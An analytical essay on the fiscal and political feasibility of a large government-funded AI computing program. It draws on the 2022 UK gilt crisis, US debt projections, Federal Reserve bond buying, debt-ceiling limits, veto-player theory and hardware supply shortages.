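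Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the following days.

| Date | Event | Change in long-term yields, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Bank of England raises its interest rate and confirms plans to sell gilts | +20 |
| 23 September | Government announces the tax cuts | +30 |
| 26 September | Pension fund managers warn of forced sales | +50 |
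| 27 September | Yields fall in the morning, then jump | −20, then +67 |
| 28 September | Bank of England starts buying gilts | More than −100 |

Before that week, the largest one-day rise in the 30-year yield since 2000 had been 29 basis points.

The Bank of England bought gilts on 13 working days, ending on 14 October 2022. It had said it could buy up to £65 billion but bought only £19.3 billion, because it accepted only low prices (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023, *Financial stability buy/sell tools*). It had sold all of these gilts by 12 January 2023.

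The purchases calmed the market for about a week. Yields then began to rise again, and on 10 and 11 October the Bank doubled its daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts. It refused to extend the deadline. On 14 October, the last day of purchases, Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed Kwarteng and gave up a large cut in company tax. She had already dropped a tax cut for the highest earners on 3 October. The new finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining tax cuts on 17 October, which brought the reversals to about £32 billion a year. Truss resigned three days later.

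### Why pension funds had to sell

Many British employers have promised their workers fixed pensions decades in advance. To make sure they can pay, their pension schemes buy long-term gilts, often through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes' own money would cover. According to Cunliffe, schemes had more than £1 trillion in LDI strategies.

Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, give an example of how borrowing can wipe out an LDI fund. A pension scheme puts £30 into the fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £120, the same as the debt, and the fund has no money of its own left. A one-percentage-point rise in yields is enough to cut the price of a 20-year gilt by that much. Most funds had borrowed less than this relative to their own money. Across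 the industry, assets were a little under twice the funds' own money at the start of September and rose to 2.7 times in the week of the tax cuts.

A fund in this position has to get more cash from its pension schemes or sell gilts to repay its lenders. The schemes had enough money. Pinter and colleagues calculate that the funds' debt was at most 15 to 20% of the combined assets of the schemes and funds. But trustees often had to approve a transfer, and a pooled fund had to collect from many small schemes at once, while prices changed by the hour. So the funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down further and forced other funds to sell.

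By the evening of 26 September, managers were warning the Bank of sales of at least £50 billion in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. The following evening they said that some funds would probably have to start closing the next morning. The lenders would then have taken the funds' gilts and sold them too.

### How much the budget was to blame

Pinter and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by comparing gilts of similar length. The government's plans lowered the price of every gilt, so if a gilt that LDI funds owned a lot of fell further than one they owned little of, their selling probably caused the difference. At the worst point, this difference was about 7%. They concluded that forced selling caused about half of the total fall in gilt prices, and fiscal policy probably caused the other half. Their full paper, *Fire Sales of Safe Assets* (2024), puts the effect of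 forced selling on prices at about 10%, also roughly half of the total fall.

The half attributed to fiscal policy is whatever forced selling did not explain, so it includes anything else that moved prices that week, such as the Bank's plan to sell gilts. Yields had already risen by 20 basis points the day before the tax cuts. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out any effect of forced selling on gilts that the funds did not own, and the Bank's purchases stopped the selling before it reached its full extent.

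Truss has since blamed the pension funds for most of the crisis, citing research by Bank economists. A former Bank official rejected that view in Central Banking's *BoE and bond vigilantes ‘not responsible for 2022 gilts crisis’*. The tax cuts and the funds' sales were linked, because the funds sold in response to jumps in yields and the tax cuts set off the largest ones. A government can't know in advance which investors have borrowed too much, but it can avoid surprising them with its budget plans.

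The 30-year yield rose by about 130 basis points between the tax cuts and the Bank's purchases. Even half of that, 65 basis points, is a lot for a budget change of 1.8% of GDP. Cotton's *Debt, Deficits, and Interest Rates*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses American data to estimate that an unexpected rise in the deficit of 1% of GDP adds 8.1 basis points to the ten-year yield. At that rate, the British cuts should have added about 15. The comparison is rough, because long gilts and ten-year American bonds can behave differently. Still, Germany announced far more borrowing in 2025, and its ten-year yield rose by only 30 to 40 basis points. Germany started with less debt, and its leaders said what the money was for.

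The speed of the rise in yields also mattered. In September 2025 the 30-year gilt yield was 5.4%, higher than during the crisis, but there was no panic (AJ Bell, *Three years after the mini-Budget, why isn’t the market panicking*, 2025). The yield had taken three years to reach that level, and pension funds had borrowed less and kept more cash ready. An emergency AI program would be sudden, so its planners would have to worry about how quickly yields rise as well as how far.

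### The debt equation

Most governments that borrow too much do not face a crisis in four days. The debt grows, interest takes more of the budget, and each later program becomes harder to pay for. A short equation describes this process. At the end of a year, a government owes what it owed before, plus a year's interest, plus its primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest. Meanwhile the economy has also grown. Dividing the debt by GDP gives:

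next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The interest rate here is the average on all the government's debt. The growth rate includes inflation, and the primary deficit is a share of GDP.

The latest full projections from the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026), published in February, give the American figures. Debt held by the public was to reach $32.1 trillion, or 100.6% of GDP, in fiscal 2026. The interest bill for 2027 comes to about 3.45% of that debt, the figures imply GDP growth of about 4.4%, and the primary deficit is 2.3% of GDP. So the ratio for 2027 should be:

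100.6 × 1.0345 ÷ 1.044 + 2.3 = 102.0%

CBO's own projection is 102.1%. The small gap comes from rounding and from borrowing that isn't counted in the deficit, such as money for federal loans.

### Five years of borrowing for AI

Suppose the United States borrows 1% of GDP for AI every year from 2027 to 2031. The new debt costs 5% a year, close to what the Treasury paid on ten-year bonds in early December 2026, and GDP grows by 4% a year, about the average in CBO's projections. Applying the equation to this extra debt alone, each year's borrowing grows by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.04, or 1.0096, in every later year. After five years the total is:

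1 + 1.0096 + 1.0096² + 1.0096³ + 1.0096⁴ = 5.1% of GDP

A program three or ten times as large adds three or ten times as much. Without any AI program, CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 102% of GDP in 2027 to 120% in 2036, reaching about 110% in 2031, when GDP would be about $38.8 trillion.

Extra debt also raises the yield on the government's other borrowing. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates* (Schafer, 2024) reports that CBO assumes long-run interest rates rise by 2 basis points for each percentage point increase in the ratio of debt to GDP. The last column of the table shows the annual cost of this increase once the Treasury had replaced all its old debt at the higher rate.

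| Yearly program | Cost in 2027 | Added debt by 2031 | Debt ratio in 2031 | Yearly interest on the added debt | Rise in yields | Yearly cost of that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | $333 billion | $2.0 trillion | 115% | $99 billion | 10 basis points | $46 billion |
| 3% of GDP | $1.0 trillion | $5.9 trillion | 125% | $297 billion | 31 basis points | $149 billion |
| 10% of GDP | $3.3 trillion | $19.8 trillion | 161% | $989 billion | 102 basis points | $638 billion |

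The 1% program is slightly larger than an Apollo-sized one. It would eventually add $145 billion a year to an interest bill that CBO put at $1.04 trillion for 2026, which is expensive but not alarming. A 3% program would cost more each year than the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, and interest on its debt would exceed 1% of GDP every year after the program ended. A 10% program would add $1.6 trillion a year in interest, more than the government now pays on all its debt.

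Other economists think the effect on yields is larger. The Dallas Fed estimates 3 basis points for each percentage point increase in the ratio of debt to GDP. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that recent studies cluster around 4 basis points, which would double the figures in the last two columns. At that rate, the 10% program would raise yields by two percentage points and cost another $1.3 trillion a year through that effect alone.

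All these estimates are for a fairly gradual rise in debt, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen if a government added 51 points in five years. Lenders might accept that increase in a war they expected to end, or they might stop believing that any later Congress would raise taxes enough to pay them.

### American yields in 2026

The table's projections start from a forecast that is already out of date. On 8 October 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield was more than a percentage point above CBO's February forecast, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). The committee, which campaigns for smaller deficits, calculates in *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* that a gap of that size, if it lasted, would add $3.5 trillion to the debt by 2036. The five-year AI program of 1% of GDP would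 add about $2.5 trillion by then, including interest. The year's rise in yields may therefore already have used up more of the government's room to borrow than the AI program would.

The 30-year Treasury yield was at its lowest of the past year, 4.63%, on 27 February, the day before the Iran war began. It peaked at 5.66% on 5 October and had fallen to 5.30% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The rise from low to peak was about 100 basis points, similar to Britain's in 2022, but it took seven months. Roll Call's *‘Unsustainable’ fiscal path, debt limit fight awaits Congress* (2026) links the higher rates to the war, inflation and the volume of corporate bonds investors were being asked to buy. Technology companies have sold many bonds to pay for data centers, so a public AI program would compete with private AI construction for the same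 lenders.

The ten-year US Treasury yield was about 5% in early December. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026) reports a one-day rise of 13 basis points. On 27 November, ten-year government bond yields were about 5.2% in Britain and 3.3% in Germany, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

The American deficit for fiscal 2026 was also larger than CBO had expected, at $2 trillion, or about 6% of GDP, compared with the $1.85 trillion it projected in February. CBO's director, Phil Swagel, called a structural deficit of that size unprecedented for an economy without a pandemic or a global conflict (Pringle 2026, *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*). Governments usually keep deficits small in ordinary years so that they can borrow in a crisis. The United States would enter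 an AI emergency already running a deficit three times the size of Britain's tax cuts, relative to GDP.

The United States also has advantages that Britain lacks. Central banks and companies all over the world hold dollars, and no other market is large enough for them to move to quickly. Investors frightened by a war or a stock market crash often buy Treasury bonds, which lowers the yield. But this protection has limits. In April 2025 the ten-year yield rose by almost half a percentage point within days of President Trump's announcement of worldwide tariffs, and he suspended many of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market.

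### March 2020 and the Federal Reserve

The US Treasury market failed in a different way in March 2020, just before Congress passed the CARES Act. As the pandemic spread, investors first bought Treasury bonds for safety, and on 9 March the ten-year yield closed near 0.5%. Then foreign central banks, investment funds and companies all wanted cash at once, and they sold Treasuries because those were the easiest to sell. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily to profit from tiny price differences between Treasury bonds and futures, which are contracts to buy bonds later. When those differences moved against them, many had to sell too. By 18 March the yield was close to 1.2%, although yields normally fall when the economy is collapsing, as it was then.

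On 15 March 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasury bonds, and eight days later it removed the limit. It bought up to $75 billion a day, and on 8 April it held about $1.1 trillion more Treasury debt than four weeks earlier. Trading returned to normal. The Treasury then borrowed about $2.75 trillion between April and June, by far the most it had ever borrowed in a quarter, and the ten-year yield stayed below 1%.

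The largest emergency borrowing in recent American history took place while the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on the same scale. Investors still had confidence in the government but wanted cash, and the Federal Reserve can create as much of it as they want.

The government still paid interest on this borrowing after these purchases. The Federal Reserve buys a bond by crediting a bank's account, on which it pays interest at its current short-term rate. The government as a whole has therefore exchanged fixed-rate debt for debt whose rate can change overnight. This was very cheap in 2020, when short-term rates were almost zero. After 2022, the Federal Reserve paid banks more than it earned on its bonds, and it stopped sending most of its usual profits to the Treasury.

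The Federal Reserve kept buying Treasury debt for two years and ended with more than twice as much as it held before the pandemic. The Bank of England's purchases in 2022 were much smaller, and they did not become a way to finance the government because the Bank set a fixed end date and resold the bonds quickly.

American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that year that government aid to households may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and the economist Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early rise to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods. An AI program costing several percent of GDP could raise inflation through both extra demand and shortages, because it would need chips, transformers, electricians and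 power, which are all already scarce.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve could buy bonds without hesitation because inflation was below its 2% target. In December 2026 it was raising interest rates, and on 1 December market prices fully reflected another increase expected on the 9th, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). The Federal Reserve could still rescue a bond market that had stopped working, as the Bank of England did when inflation was near 10%. But holding yields down for years so that the government could pay for data centers would contradict its policy of raising rates.

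The United States set a precedent for large emergency borrowing in the Second World War. From 1942 the Federal Reserve kept the yield on long-term Treasury bonds at or below 2.5%, while the debt rose to 106% of GDP by 1946. The government held down inflation during the war with price controls and rationing. When it removed most of the controls in 1946, prices rose by about 18% in a year. The inflation reduced the real value of the debt, at the expense of people who had bought war bonds. The Federal Reserve did not regain control of long-term rates until 1951. A 10% program might be possible on these terms, but voters would have to accept something close to a war economy.

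### The debt ceiling and the lost ratings

Congress also limits the Treasury's total debt, and this debt ceiling has been $41.1 trillion since July 2025. On 27 November 2026 the debt subject to the limit was $40.62 trillion and rising by about $8 billion a day, according to *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (Pringle, 2026). The $40.62 trillion is higher than the $32 trillion in the debt equation because it includes what the government owes to its own trust funds, such as the one for Social Security.

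At that pace the Treasury would use up the remaining $480 billion under the debt limit in 60 days, although its borrowing varies with tax payments and refunds. The Bipartisan Policy Center expects the Treasury to reach the limit in February or March 2027 (Rainey, 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). The Treasury could then postpone payments into government retirement funds and use similar measures for another six to nine months. After that, probably around October, it could no longer pay all its bills on time.

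An AI program of 1% of GDP would add about $0.9 billion a day to the borrowing and bring these dates forward only slightly. A 10% program would add $9 billion a day, more than doubling the pace of borrowing. An appropriation does not raise the debt ceiling by itself, so Congress could approve the money and still leave the Treasury unable to borrow it.

Congress avoided this problem in both of its fastest recent rescues. The bank rescue law of October 2008 itself raised the debt ceiling. The CARES Act of March 2020 did not need to, because an earlier law had suspended the ceiling until the middle of 2021. An AI emergency law could also raise the ceiling, but this would give members who dislike the program one more thing to bargain over.

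Arguments over the debt ceiling have already damaged the US government's credit rating, an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P took away the top grade in August 2011, days after Congress had come close to refusing an increase, and Fitch did so in August 2023, two months after another standoff. Moody's followed in May 2025, mainly because of rising debt and interest costs. The downgrades have mattered less than their publicity suggests. After S&P's decision, investors bought Treasury bonds and the yield fell. Most lenders already know the state of the American budget without an agency's help, but they would learn something new from a missed payment during an AI program.

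### Would AI pay for itself?

Supporters of a large program can argue that the table leaves out the benefit. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government collects more tax and the debt shrinks relative to GDP. The program could pay for itself this way if it raised growth enough.

The federal government collects about 17.5% of GDP in revenue. The 1% program would eventually cost $145 billion a year in interest, including its effect on yields. For tax revenue to rise by that much, the economy would have to be about $830 billion larger than it would otherwise have been, or 2.1% of GDP in 2031. The 3% program would require a 6.6% increase, and the 10% program about 24%. The 2.1% increase is quite plausible for a technology that is changing most office work, but it would cover the interest only if the public program caused it. If private companies would have built the same AI systems anyway,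 the government would have received the extra tax revenue without borrowing, and the program would only add debt.

The share of GDP that reaches the Treasury might also fall. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's earnings. Pringle notes that if AI systems replace workers, income tax receipts could shrink even as the economy grows, because profits are usually taxed at a lower rate than wages. Congress could change the tax system to prevent this, but lenders would have to guess whether it would do so. Swagel said in October that stronger growth would help with the deficit but was "not enough".

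A less obvious difficulty is that expected growth raises interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher return. A standard formula in economics expresses this:

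real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now rather than later, and growth is measured per person. θ (theta) is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to someone as they get richer, and economists often set it between 1 and 2.

Suppose impatience is 1% and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5% a year. If θ is 1, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 6%, as much as growth does. If θ is 2, it rises from 5% to 11%, twice as much as growth does. The debt equation shows what this would do to a government that owes 110% of GDP, once it has replaced all its debt at the new rate. The table starts from an interest rate of 5% and growth of 4%, as in the AI example, and leaves out the primary deficit.

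| Case | Interest rate | Growth | Debt ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 5% | 4% | 111.1% |
| AI boom, θ = 1 | 8% | 7% | 111.0% |
| AI boom, θ = 2 | 11% | 7% | 114.1% |

When θ is 1, faster growth does almost nothing to shrink the old debt, and the government gains only from the extra tax revenue. When θ is 2, faster growth makes the old debt harder to sustain, so the government gains only if the extra revenue outweighs that effect.

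The size of this effect in practice is disputed. Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. But many other things move interest rates, and the historical link between growth and rates is loose. In recent decades, aging populations and large savings in Asia probably held rates down. If most of the gains from AI went to a few rich people who saved them, rates might rise much less than the formula implies. Chow and colleagues also argue that fear of an AI catastrophe would raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future that may not come. An emergency program might begin when that fear is high, so the government might have to borrow at higher rates.

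The timing is also unfavorable, because bond prices change as soon as investors change their minds, while new tax revenue arrives only after companies have built the data centers and the economy has grown. Around a third of the Treasury's debt falls due within a year. If rates rose by three percentage points, refinancing that debt would add roughly $320 billion to the yearly interest bill, about as much as the 1% program would cost.

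Lenders who did not expect any growth would see only a larger deficit and would want a higher yield. Truss's government had also promised its lenders growth. It called its tax cuts the Growth Plan and said they would help raise Britain's growth to 2.5% a year.

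## State-directed and market economies compared

The type of economy can explain only part of how fast a government spends, because speed varies widely within each country. The US Congress took eight days to pass a law worth 8% of GDP and 26 months to pass one worth 0.2%. China's policy banks put 500 billion yuan into projects in a month, while its much smaller national AI fund had invested about 9% of its money after 21 months.

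The table lists the main cases. For pending requests, day counts end on 3 December 2026. Where governments do not publish payment dates, month counts end at the first award, allocation or purchase of shares.

| Case | Days from proposal to decision | Months from decision to first outlay | Share of GDP | Source of money | What slowed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, CARES Act, 2020 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.0% | Federal borrowing | Two failed Senate votes |
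| US, bank rescue, 2008 | 13 | Under 1 | 4.7% | Federal borrowing | Defeat in the House |
| US, Recovery Act, 2009 | 22 | Within weeks | 5.3% | Federal borrowing | Slow construction projects |
| US, CHIPS Act, 2022 | About 790 | 28 | 0.2% | Federal borrowing | Disagreement between chambers, then contract talks |
| US, border wall money, 2019 | 200 | Not published | 0.02% | Existing military construction money | Lawsuits, though most spending went ahead |
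| US, AI Arsenal, 2026 | Over 210, undecided | None | 0.14% | Planned reconciliation bill | No Senate vote |
| US, spy-agency chips, 2026 | Over 190, undecided | None known | 0.03% | New appropriation | Probably the dispute over the Iran war |
| US, Iran war request, 2026 | 162, undecided | None | 0.26% | New appropriation | Dispute over the war |
| China, stimulus, 2008 | 51, from the collapse of Lehman Brothers | Just over 1 | 12.5% | Mostly bank loans to local financing companies | Local governments' lack of money |
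| China, extra bonds, 2023 | 5 | Within 4 | 0.8% | Central government bonds | Choosing projects |
| China, policy-bank funds, 2025 | 150–180 | 1 | 0.4% | Policy-bank borrowing | Preparation before the launch |
| China, national AI fund, 2025 | Not published | Not published | 0.04% | State chip fund | Judging companies and pricing shares |
| Germany, infrastructure fund, 2025 | 17 | 6 | 11.5% over 12 years | Federal borrowing | Late budget |
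| EU, pandemic recovery, 2020 | About 56 | About 13 | Over 5% | Joint EU bonds | Ratification by 27 countries |
| EU, defense loans, 2025 | 84 | About 8 | 0.8% | Joint EU bonds | National spending plans |
| EU, AI gigafactories, 2025 | 660, no site chosen | None | 0.2% | EU, national and private money | A change in the law, then national budgets |
| South Korea, AI chips, 2025 | 13 | 3 | 0.07% | Mostly borrowing | Choosing cloud companies |
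| Japan, chip and AI plan, 2024 | 36 | 3 | 1.6% by fiscal 2030 | Special bonds | Yearly decisions on support |
| UAE, MGX, 2024 | Not published | 7 | 18% (reported goal) | Sovereign wealth | Setting up a new organization |
| Britain, tax cuts, 2022 | Same day | Mostly cancelled after 24 days | 1.8% | Government borrowing | Bond market |

These durations make Chinese and Gulf governments look faster than they are. A bill in Congress has a public starting date, but Chinese and Gulf leaders usually discuss a plan in private and announce it once they agree, so the durations leave out that discussion. Plans they considered and dropped leave no public record, so China may also have stalled requests like the American ones.

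### How many actors can block a decision

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. The United States generally has three: the president, the House and the Senate. Britain has one, because a single party usually controls the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay a money bill for only a month. Each party in a coalition government also counts as a veto player, so Italy had four in 1995. By this definition, China probably has one, the leadership of the Communist Party.

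Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more, and when each is more united internally. Two veto players who want exactly the same thing count as one. The theory is about how easily policy can change, so using it to predict how many days a decision takes is an extrapolation.

The number of veto players helps to explain the worst delays, since all four undecided cases are in the United States and the EU, where many actors have to agree. But it does not explain the fastest decisions. The CARES Act passed in eight days, although it needed the approval of three veto players and part of the Democratic minority in the Senate. The leaders of 27 EU countries agreed unanimously on the pandemic recovery plan in eight weeks. The United States had the same institutions in 2020 and 2026, so something else must account for the difference between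 those years.

American leaders can sometimes take away an opponent's power to block a bill, but the opponent may then use another bill as leverage. Reconciliation would have let Senate Republicans pass the Pentagon's extra $350 billion without any Democratic votes, but Democrats could still block the stopgap law that keeps agencies open. Lynch reports in *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out* that Senator Ron Johnson cited the Democrats' shutdown threat as a reason not to try reconciliation.

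A government with one veto player can also reverse its decisions easily. Tsebelis notes that people in Britain often complain about policy reversals, and the 2022 tax cuts were an extreme example. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a common view among researchers that governments better able to change policy are less able to sustain it. A company that borrows to build a data center needs the government to still want the computing in five years. But having more veto players does not guarantee this. The Trump administration cancelled most of the CHIPS Act's research awards without a vote in Congress.

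### Agreement that there is an emergency

The CARES Act, the bank rescue and the Recovery Act each passed within about three weeks, during economic crises that voters could see. South Korea quickly approved AI money in a bill for wildfire victims. A shared emergency brings veto players' positions so close together that their number matters less.

Germany fits this explanation badly. It acted much faster in 2025 than in 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though it faced no comparable shock at home in 2025. That year the parties had a deadline and enough money to share with those who could have blocked the deal. A government could create the same conditions for an AI program without waiting for a disaster.

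The Iran war is harder for this explanation to account for, because Congress had not funded it after more than five months. In late November there was still a real chance that the Pentagon would get no more money that year, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Weigh Limits On Trump’s Iran War* (2026). Political Wire's *Senators Get Serious On Iran War Curbs* (2026) reported that by December senators of both parties agreed that the Pentagon needed munitions, but neither party was united behind the proposed limits on the war. Politicians therefore need to agree on the response as well as on the emergency. Even if everyone in Congress feared a Chinese lead in AI, some members might want to build more data centers, while others might want to restrict chip exports or negotiate a pause.

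### Whether a way to pay already exists

The time from decision to first outlay follows a clearer pattern. Governments that used an existing channel, such as tax refunds, local projects already prepared, or cloud companies with spare buildings, began paying or choosing recipients within four months. Those that had to create a fund, an office or a new legal basis took at least six months, and the CHIPS Act took 28 months. This holds in China, South Korea, the United States and Europe. The 2008 bank rescue is hard to classify because the Treasury created the program within weeks but already knew which large banks it wanted to pay first.

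The UAE's experience shows that having no one who can block a decision does little to speed up funding if the government has no channel for spending the money. The UAE's MGX took more than twice as long to buy its first shares as South Korea took to choose its chip buyers after a vote in parliament.

China's national AI fund fits none of the three explanations well. A single leadership controls the fund and calls AI a priority, and the money came from an existing chip fund. The AI fund still invested slowly, because the existing channel delivered money to the fund but not to companies.

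China's government once announced a stimulus worth 12.5% of GDP, so the fund's small size probably reflects a choice. DeepSeek could raise money without the state, Chinese developers lacked chips more than cash, and Beijing could use cheap bank credit for data center buildings and power lines. The fund is therefore poor evidence of how much China could spend if its leaders saw an emergency.

A comparison of 20 selected cases can't settle which explanation matters most. Tsebelis warns that when researchers compare a few countries that differ in many ways, they can't easily tell which difference caused the result. Still, the cases suggest that political agreement mostly determines how soon a government decides, and that the payment channel determines how soon money moves after that. State-directed economies have an advantage when agreement is weak, because fewer people can hold up the decision.

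### Why limits on rulers can make borrowing cheaper

Britain's tax cuts faced only one veto player and could be delivered through the existing tax system, but lenders still stopped them. Lenders trust a government partly based on how easily it can break its promises, so the limits that slow a government down may also help it borrow.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses English history to argue that rulers can struggle to borrow in wartime. A ruler can refuse to repay his debts. Wanting to borrow again gives him a reason to repay, but that reason weakens in a war he might lose. Suppose a king owes £100,000 and values being able to borrow again at £10,000 a year. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, that ability is worth £200,000 today (10,000 ÷ 0.05), and he repays. If he fears for his throne and discounts the future at 20%, it is worth only £50,000, and he gains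 by defaulting. Lenders can foresee this, so they refuse to lend to him when he needs the money most.

The Stuart kings of the 17th century often behaved this way. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow in London or abroad.

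After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter its agreements, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent to the Crown. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan, and judges became independent of the Crown. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loans, so a king who stopped paying interest would have ruined the institution he needed for the next loan.

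The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly because of war with France. As a share of national income, it rose from 2–3% to about 40%, or roughly four percentage points a year. Lenders filled the Bank of England's first loan, worth about 3% of national income, within two weeks. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s, and prices rose only modestly.

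Other historians dispute how much the constitution had to do with it. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply that shares the original's title, found that lenders still demanded a high risk premium on British debt for decades after 1688, and that the premium even rose. This weakens the claim that Britain could borrow cheaply more than the claim that it could borrow a lot, since its debt did grow enormously. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of the Revolution but credits a different set of reforms.

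In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Schultz and Weingast extended the argument to modern rivalries, claiming that governments with limited powers can borrow more, and at lower interest rates, during long international competition. Several later studies found no such advantage. One study, which covered 80 developing countries between 1971 and 1997, found that democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts.

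*Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) argues that those studies overlooked governments that could not borrow. Between 1987 and 2003, democracies had a credit rating from Moody's or Standard & Poor's in 67% of yearly observations, compared with 17% for autocracies. The rated autocracies were unusual, mostly oil monarchies and large emerging economies such as China. After adjusting for which governments were missing, Beaulieu and colleagues found that democracies had better access to international lenders and better ratings. The ratings result also depends on treating a country's wealth as partly a product of its political system, an assumption critics could reject.

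The American debt ceiling shows that some veto powers make lenders less secure. English lenders were safer because the king could not break a promise to them without Parliament's consent. Under the debt ceiling, however, Congress can block borrowing that the Treasury may need to pay its existing debts. Beaulieu and colleagues mention the 2011 downgrade of American debt as a possible counterexample to the theory that veto powers protect lenders.

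China is an exception too. It borrows far more cheaply than the United States, partly because capital controls keep savings in the country. Its lending quotas for state banks somewhat resemble the Stuarts' forced loans, although Chinese depositors get their money back. These policies give Beijing plenty of room to borrow at home, at savers' expense.

If the theory is right, a government that decides slowly can borrow more from lenders who are free to refuse. Germany is the best modern example among these cases. Sixteen years under a strict debt limit had left it with low debt, and when two-thirds of each chamber voted to loosen the limit, yields rose by less than half a percentage point. This borrowing advantage would matter most in a rivalry lasting years. The United States, China or Germany could finance a single program of 1% of GDP, so in the first months the speed of the decision would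 matter more.

### What money cannot buy at once

Every government would run into the same shortages. Advanced chips need high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the memory to the processor, and few factories can make the memory or do the packaging. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes shortages across several industries to demand for this memory. One supplier told customers that some orders for circuit boards take up to 30 months, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*. In August 2026, Desmond blamed the largest cloud companies for shortages of many kinds of equipment and expected no relief that year (*IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope*).

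Power connections take even longer. A large transformer, which lowers the voltage from a transmission line to a level a building can use, arrives on average 128 weeks after the order. The largest ones take 144 weeks, according to a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The 128-week wait, about 29 months, is slightly longer than the wait for the first large CHIPS Act payment.

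Builders also lack skilled workers. Killian (2026) reports in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that the shortage could slow construction even where companies have billions of dollars to spend. A government can pay electricians more, but in the short run this mostly draws them away from other building sites.

When supply is fixed, extra public money changes who gets the equipment but not how much is produced. Suppose the four largest American technology companies spend $740 billion in a year on everything that suppliers can deliver, and the government adds $333 billion, or 1% of GDP. If the companies keep their budgets unchanged, $1,073 billion buys the same goods and prices rise by 45%. The government gets 31% of the equipment and the companies get the remaining 69%. If the government instead uses priority orders to buy at the old price, it gets 45%, leaving 55% for the companies.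 Real markets are less rigid, because some buyers would wait and some suppliers could add shifts, but the example shows why spending can rise much faster than computing capacity.

Private buyers have already begun to displace each other. TechRadar reports that HP and Dell are struggling to secure circuit boards for 2027 because AI servers use so many. Canon expects the shortage to cost its medical business about 90 billion yen in sales, twice its earlier estimate. Shortages affect AI developers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that Anthropic had suffered outages and sometimes rationed use of its Claude models at busy times. A public program that took computing from such a company could slow the research it was meant to speed up.

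Supply grows if buyers commit early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. A government could likewise order transformers and turbines before it had chosen sites or faced an emergency, and sell any it didn't need. It could also promise to buy memory chips for several years. Howell says the current expansion could end in overcapacity. Manufacturers who fear this would build more if the state took on part of the risk.

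### One request in three capitals

The cases above give a best-case and a bad-case timeline for each of the United States, China and Germany if their leaders all asked for 1% of GDP for AI computing on the same day. These timelines are illustrations, not forecasts, because they combine durations from different programs.

| Capital | Amount | Best case, decision | Best case, first payment | Bad case |
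|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $333 billion | Day 8 | Day 33 | Decision after 26 months, first large payment after 54 |
| Beijing | 1.4 trillion yuan (about $200 billion) | Day 5 | Day 35 | Decision after 5 months, about 9% with companies after 26 |
| Berlin | €43 billion | Day 17 | About day 200 | No site chosen after 22 months |

In Washington's best case, Congress votes as fast as it did for the CARES Act, and the Treasury pays large companies as fast as it paid the banks in 2008. In the bad case, funding moves as slowly as it did under the CHIPS Act. The request could also go unanswered, as the chip request of 2026 did.

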